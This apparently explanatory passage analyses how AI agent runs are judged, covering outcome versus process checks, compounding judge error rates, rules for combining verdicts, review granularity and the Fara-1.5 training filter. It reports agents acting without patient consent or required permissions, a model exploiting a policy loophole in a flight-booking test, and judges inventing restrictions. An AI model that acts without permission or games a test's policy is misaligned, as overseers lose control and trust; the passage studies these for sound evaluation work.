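The violations in *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act on behalf of patients, are harder to dismiss. Agents reached every required outcome in 921 runs but broke a procedural rule in 254 of them, and in 164 of those they lacked a necessary permission. Across all the runs, 82% of the permission failures concerned the patient's consent. The model that completed the most cases wasn't the one that followed procedure best. In Cao's study, by contrast, GPT-5 ranked first both before and after gating.

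### The case for judging only the result

The main argument for ignoring an agent's route is that a task can have many good routes. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) points out that under tau-bench's check of the final state, many different runs can be correct if they reach the target state. The paper uses that check alone for simplicity and consistency with other published results, and acknowledges that the check overlooks efficiency and interaction quality. For coding agents, Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises against enforcing a rigid sequence of tools on complex tasks, because the model may take an unexpected path that is entirely correct.

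Strictness had a drawback at the support desk, where Mohammadi's exact-order rule flagged more than half of the 47 real runs that the other rules had passed. A looser version that allowed extra calls still flagged 17, because the agent had escalated the case to a person without checking eligibility. Even those 17 runs may be harmless, since the check is meant to prevent wrong refunds and a person would still review the case.

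Checks of the result can also be too rigid. One of Cao and colleagues' agents correctly refused to cancel or change a ticket, then offered to book a new flight, which the policy allowed. The benchmark would have failed the run for any change to the database, so the agent passed only because the simulated customer ended the conversation before it could make the booking. *Agent Evals Are Living System Tests*, notes on Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, mentions a flight-booking test that Claude Opus 4.5 failed because it found a loophole in the policy and got the user a better outcome, though the airline might still want that to count as a failure.

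Judging only the result is reasonable when someone can inspect the whole result, mistakes are easy to undo, and nobody depends on how the agent got there. Examples include fixing a bug in code with thorough tests and reformatting a copy of a spreadsheet. Procedure should count when it protects someone in a way the result doesn't show, such as a patient whose records the agent shares. It should also count when the agent got the right result by luck. An agent that skips the eligibility check will handle an eligible customer's refund correctly but get an ineligible customer's wrong.

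A process verdict is useful only if it adds information. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) tested whether process scores help predict a withheld consequence of a run once its outcome and cost are known. On the same runs, scores from four judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters did not measurably improve the prediction, but scores from a 32-billion-parameter judge did. A developer who adds a small process judge to an outcome check may therefore gain nothing from it.

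### How small error rates add up

Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of sound steps, and any flagged step fails the run. A sound run of 120 steps passes only if the judge flags none of its steps, which has a probability of 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30%. The judge therefore rejects about 70% of such runs.

Longer runs also make the judge look better at catching faults. The next table assumes that each failed run has one faulty step, which the judge flags 80% of the time:

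| Steps in the run | Failed runs rejected | Sound runs rejected | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 83% | 18% | 65 |
| 60 | 89% | 45% | 44 |
| 120 | 94% | 70% | 24 |

If one flagged step is enough to reject a run, a longer run gives the judge more chances to reject it for the wrong reason, without making the judge any better at recognising a real fault. To reject only 10% of sound 120-step runs, the judge could flag no more than about one sound step in 1,100.

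Tests on short runs can't establish a rate that low. A judge with a false-alarm rate of 3.6% per six steps, the upper limit for Mohammadi's step checker, would reject about half of all sound 120-step runs.

Lists of requirements are shorter than lists of steps, so the errors add up less. If a run must meet ten requirements and the judge is right about each one 97% of the time, about 74% (0.97¹⁰) of good runs pass. A run that fails one requirement passes only if the judge misses that failure and gets the other nine right, which happens 2.3% of the time. Losing a quarter of the good runs is often acceptable when selecting training data, but it would badly understate an agent's success rate.

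All these figures assume that errors are independent, so a mistake on one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another. In practice, errors often have a common cause. A judge that invents a restriction, for example, may flag every step that breaks it. Suppose the judge does this in 10% of sound runs, flags 10% of the steps in those runs, and makes no mistakes in the others. It still flags 1% of sound steps overall, but it rejects about 10% of sound 120-step runs instead of 70%.

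For the ten requirements, the share of sound runs that pass can range from 70%, if no two errors fall on the same run, to 97%, if they all fall on the same runs. The results from OpenComputer are consistent with some clustering of errors. Its model judge agreed with people on 92.2% of single checks and 79% of whole runs. If the judge's errors had been independent, it would have gotten every check right on only 57% of runs. Part of the gap between 57% and 79% comes from runs that failed another check anyway, so the judge's error didn't change the verdict.

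When a judge's errors cluster, it wrongly fails fewer sound runs but is more likely to pass bad ones. A run that fails three of the ten requirements would pass about twice in 100,000 attempts if the errors were independent. If one misreading causes the judge to miss all three failures, the run could pass as often as 3% of the time. Asking the same judge again helps little in that case, as Mohammadi found with three samples per run.

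### Four rules applied to the same verdicts

The rule for combining verdicts also determines which kinds of fault matter. Suppose a developer checks the hotel booking on six points and assigns them weights that add up to 10: the right city and dates (3), a refundable rate (3), a price under €150 (1), no unrequested purchases (1), the user's approval before payment (1), and no wrong clicks (1). All but the last are mandatory. Each of the four runs below fails one check:

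| Run | Any failure rejects | At least 80% of checks | Weighted sum of at least 0.8 | All mandatory checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the wrong calendar, then closes it | Reject | Accept (5 of 6) | Accept (0.9) | Accept |
| Books a non-refundable room | Reject | Accept (5 of 6) | Reject (0.7) | Reject |
| Adds a paid loyalty scheme | Reject | Accept (5 of 6) | Accept (0.9) | Reject |
| Pays without asking the user | Reject | Accept (5 of 6) | Accept (0.9) | Reject |

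Rejecting on any failure, the default in Madvil and colleagues' framework, treats a harmless wrong click like a ruined booking. A plain threshold makes the opposite mistake and can accept both, including when it is applied to steps. If the developer allows up to three flags in a 120-step run, the judge from the earlier example rejects only 3% of sound runs. But a run with one decisive fault would pass 88% of the time, even if the judge always flagged that fault.

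The weighted sum, which the Universal Verifier uses for its process score, catches the non-refundable room because that check has a high weight. It accepts the loyalty scheme because good work elsewhere makes up for the lost point. Requiring every mandatory check to pass gives the most sensible verdicts here, but it depends on choosing those checks well. VeriCUA uses this rule for its hard requirements, with a separate status for requirements it can't settle.

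The gate in Cao and colleagues' study also makes every check mandatory, so a misstated baggage allowance disqualifies a run just as an unauthorised charge does. They suggest weighting violations by risk in future work. A developer could also make only the serious checks mandatory and use a weighted sum for the rest.

### Reviewing one action or eight

A developer could reduce the number of verdicts by having the judge review several steps at a time. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) tested how this affects judges that approve an agent's planned actions before it carries them out.

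They took correct plans for retail and personal-app tasks, then replaced one action in each with a wrong one that the system would still accept, such as cancelling another customer's order. The judge reviewed one, two, three, five or eight actions at a time, with the altered action always last. It reviewed the correct version separately. The score is the share of altered plans rejected minus the share of correct plans rejected, much like Mohammadi's Δ.

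All six judges scored best with one or two actions on both kinds of task. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B on the retail tasks:

| Actions per review | Bad plans rejected | Good plans rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 0.35 |
| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 89.5% | 54.8% | 0.35 |
| 5 | 91.5% | 80.6% | 0.11 |
| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 0.04 |

Smaller units helped the judge tell good plans from bad ones, while larger units mostly made it reject more plans of both kinds. But the smallest unit wasn't always the best. When Llama saw only one action, it often objected to mismatches that didn't exist, and showing it one earlier action removed many of these false objections. The retail tasks included only 31 good plans, so small differences between the rejection rates are uncertain.

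Much of the trouble with long reviews arose because the agent hadn't yet carried out the actions, so the judge couldn't see their results. When Han and colleagues supplied those results, Llama's rejection rate for good eight-action retail plans fell from 94% to 29%, and its score rose to 0.49. On the app tasks, the same change removed only 38% of the rise in false rejections. A judge of finished runs already has the results, so long reviews should be less of a problem.

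Combining the reviews didn't help either. Han and colleagues tried rejecting a plan if any of its five reviews contained an objection, and under that rule all six judges rejected every good retail plan. A majority vote did better, but it never beat the judge's best single review.

Errors in short reviews still add up over a run. When reviewing one action at a time, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest retail score (0.95) and rejected one of the 31 good plans. At that rate, if errors were independent, a sound run that needed ten approvals would have a 28% chance of at least one false rejection. Han and colleagues measured single reviews, so their results can't confirm that figure.

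### Three separate tests in Fara-1.5

*Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft selects runs to train a family of small web agents. GPT-5.4 attempts each task, and the run becomes training data only if it passes three separate tests.

The test for correctness depends on the site. On live websites, the run needs a process score of at least 0.8 from the Universal Verifier. On simulated sites, software compares the database before and after the run, and a judge decides whether the changes match the task "and nothing else". This comparison directly catches harmful side effects in the stored data. If the task only asks for information, the judge compares the agent's answer with a reference.

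The efficiency test checks for loops and unnecessary actions. A judge rates the run from 1 to 5, and it needs at least a 4 to pass. An agent that makes one wrong click and corrects it can still pass, but one that wanders around the site before finding the right page will probably fail, even if the result is correct. This standard is harsh for judging the work but sensible for selecting training data, because an agent trained on wandering runs would learn to wander too.

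The last test checks whether the agent asked the user when it should have. A judge classifies each task by whether the user has authorised the irreversible action, specified the task fully and supplied the necessary personal details. These three conditions combine into eight types of task, each with its own expected behaviour. If a user writes only "Please book me a flight", the agent should ask for the missing details, fill in the form and get permission before submitting it. If the user has supplied everything and said to submit the form, the agent should submit it without asking. A run that takes an irreversible step without approval fails even if the result is good.

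Requiring a run to pass all three tests prevents good work on one from making up for a failure on another. But the correctness test for live sites uses a weighted sum, so a run can pass it without delivering what the user wanted. The blueberry run in the earlier Universal Verifier example, which scored 0.92 with an empty basket, would pass that test.

Strict filters discard some good runs. If each of three tests wrongly rejected 10% of good runs and the errors were independent, only 73% of good runs would pass all three. That loss is acceptable when the developer can generate more runs.

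The 9-billion-parameter Fara-1.5 agent completed 63.4% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark that uses live websites, while its predecessor, Fara-7B, completed 34.1%. The gain can't be credited to the filters alone, because Awadallah and colleagues also changed the base model, the agent that produces the runs and the training environments.

WebTailBench's original judge marked down agents that stopped at a page asking for customer details, even when they could continue only by inventing those details. In the revised version, stopping there counts as a success.
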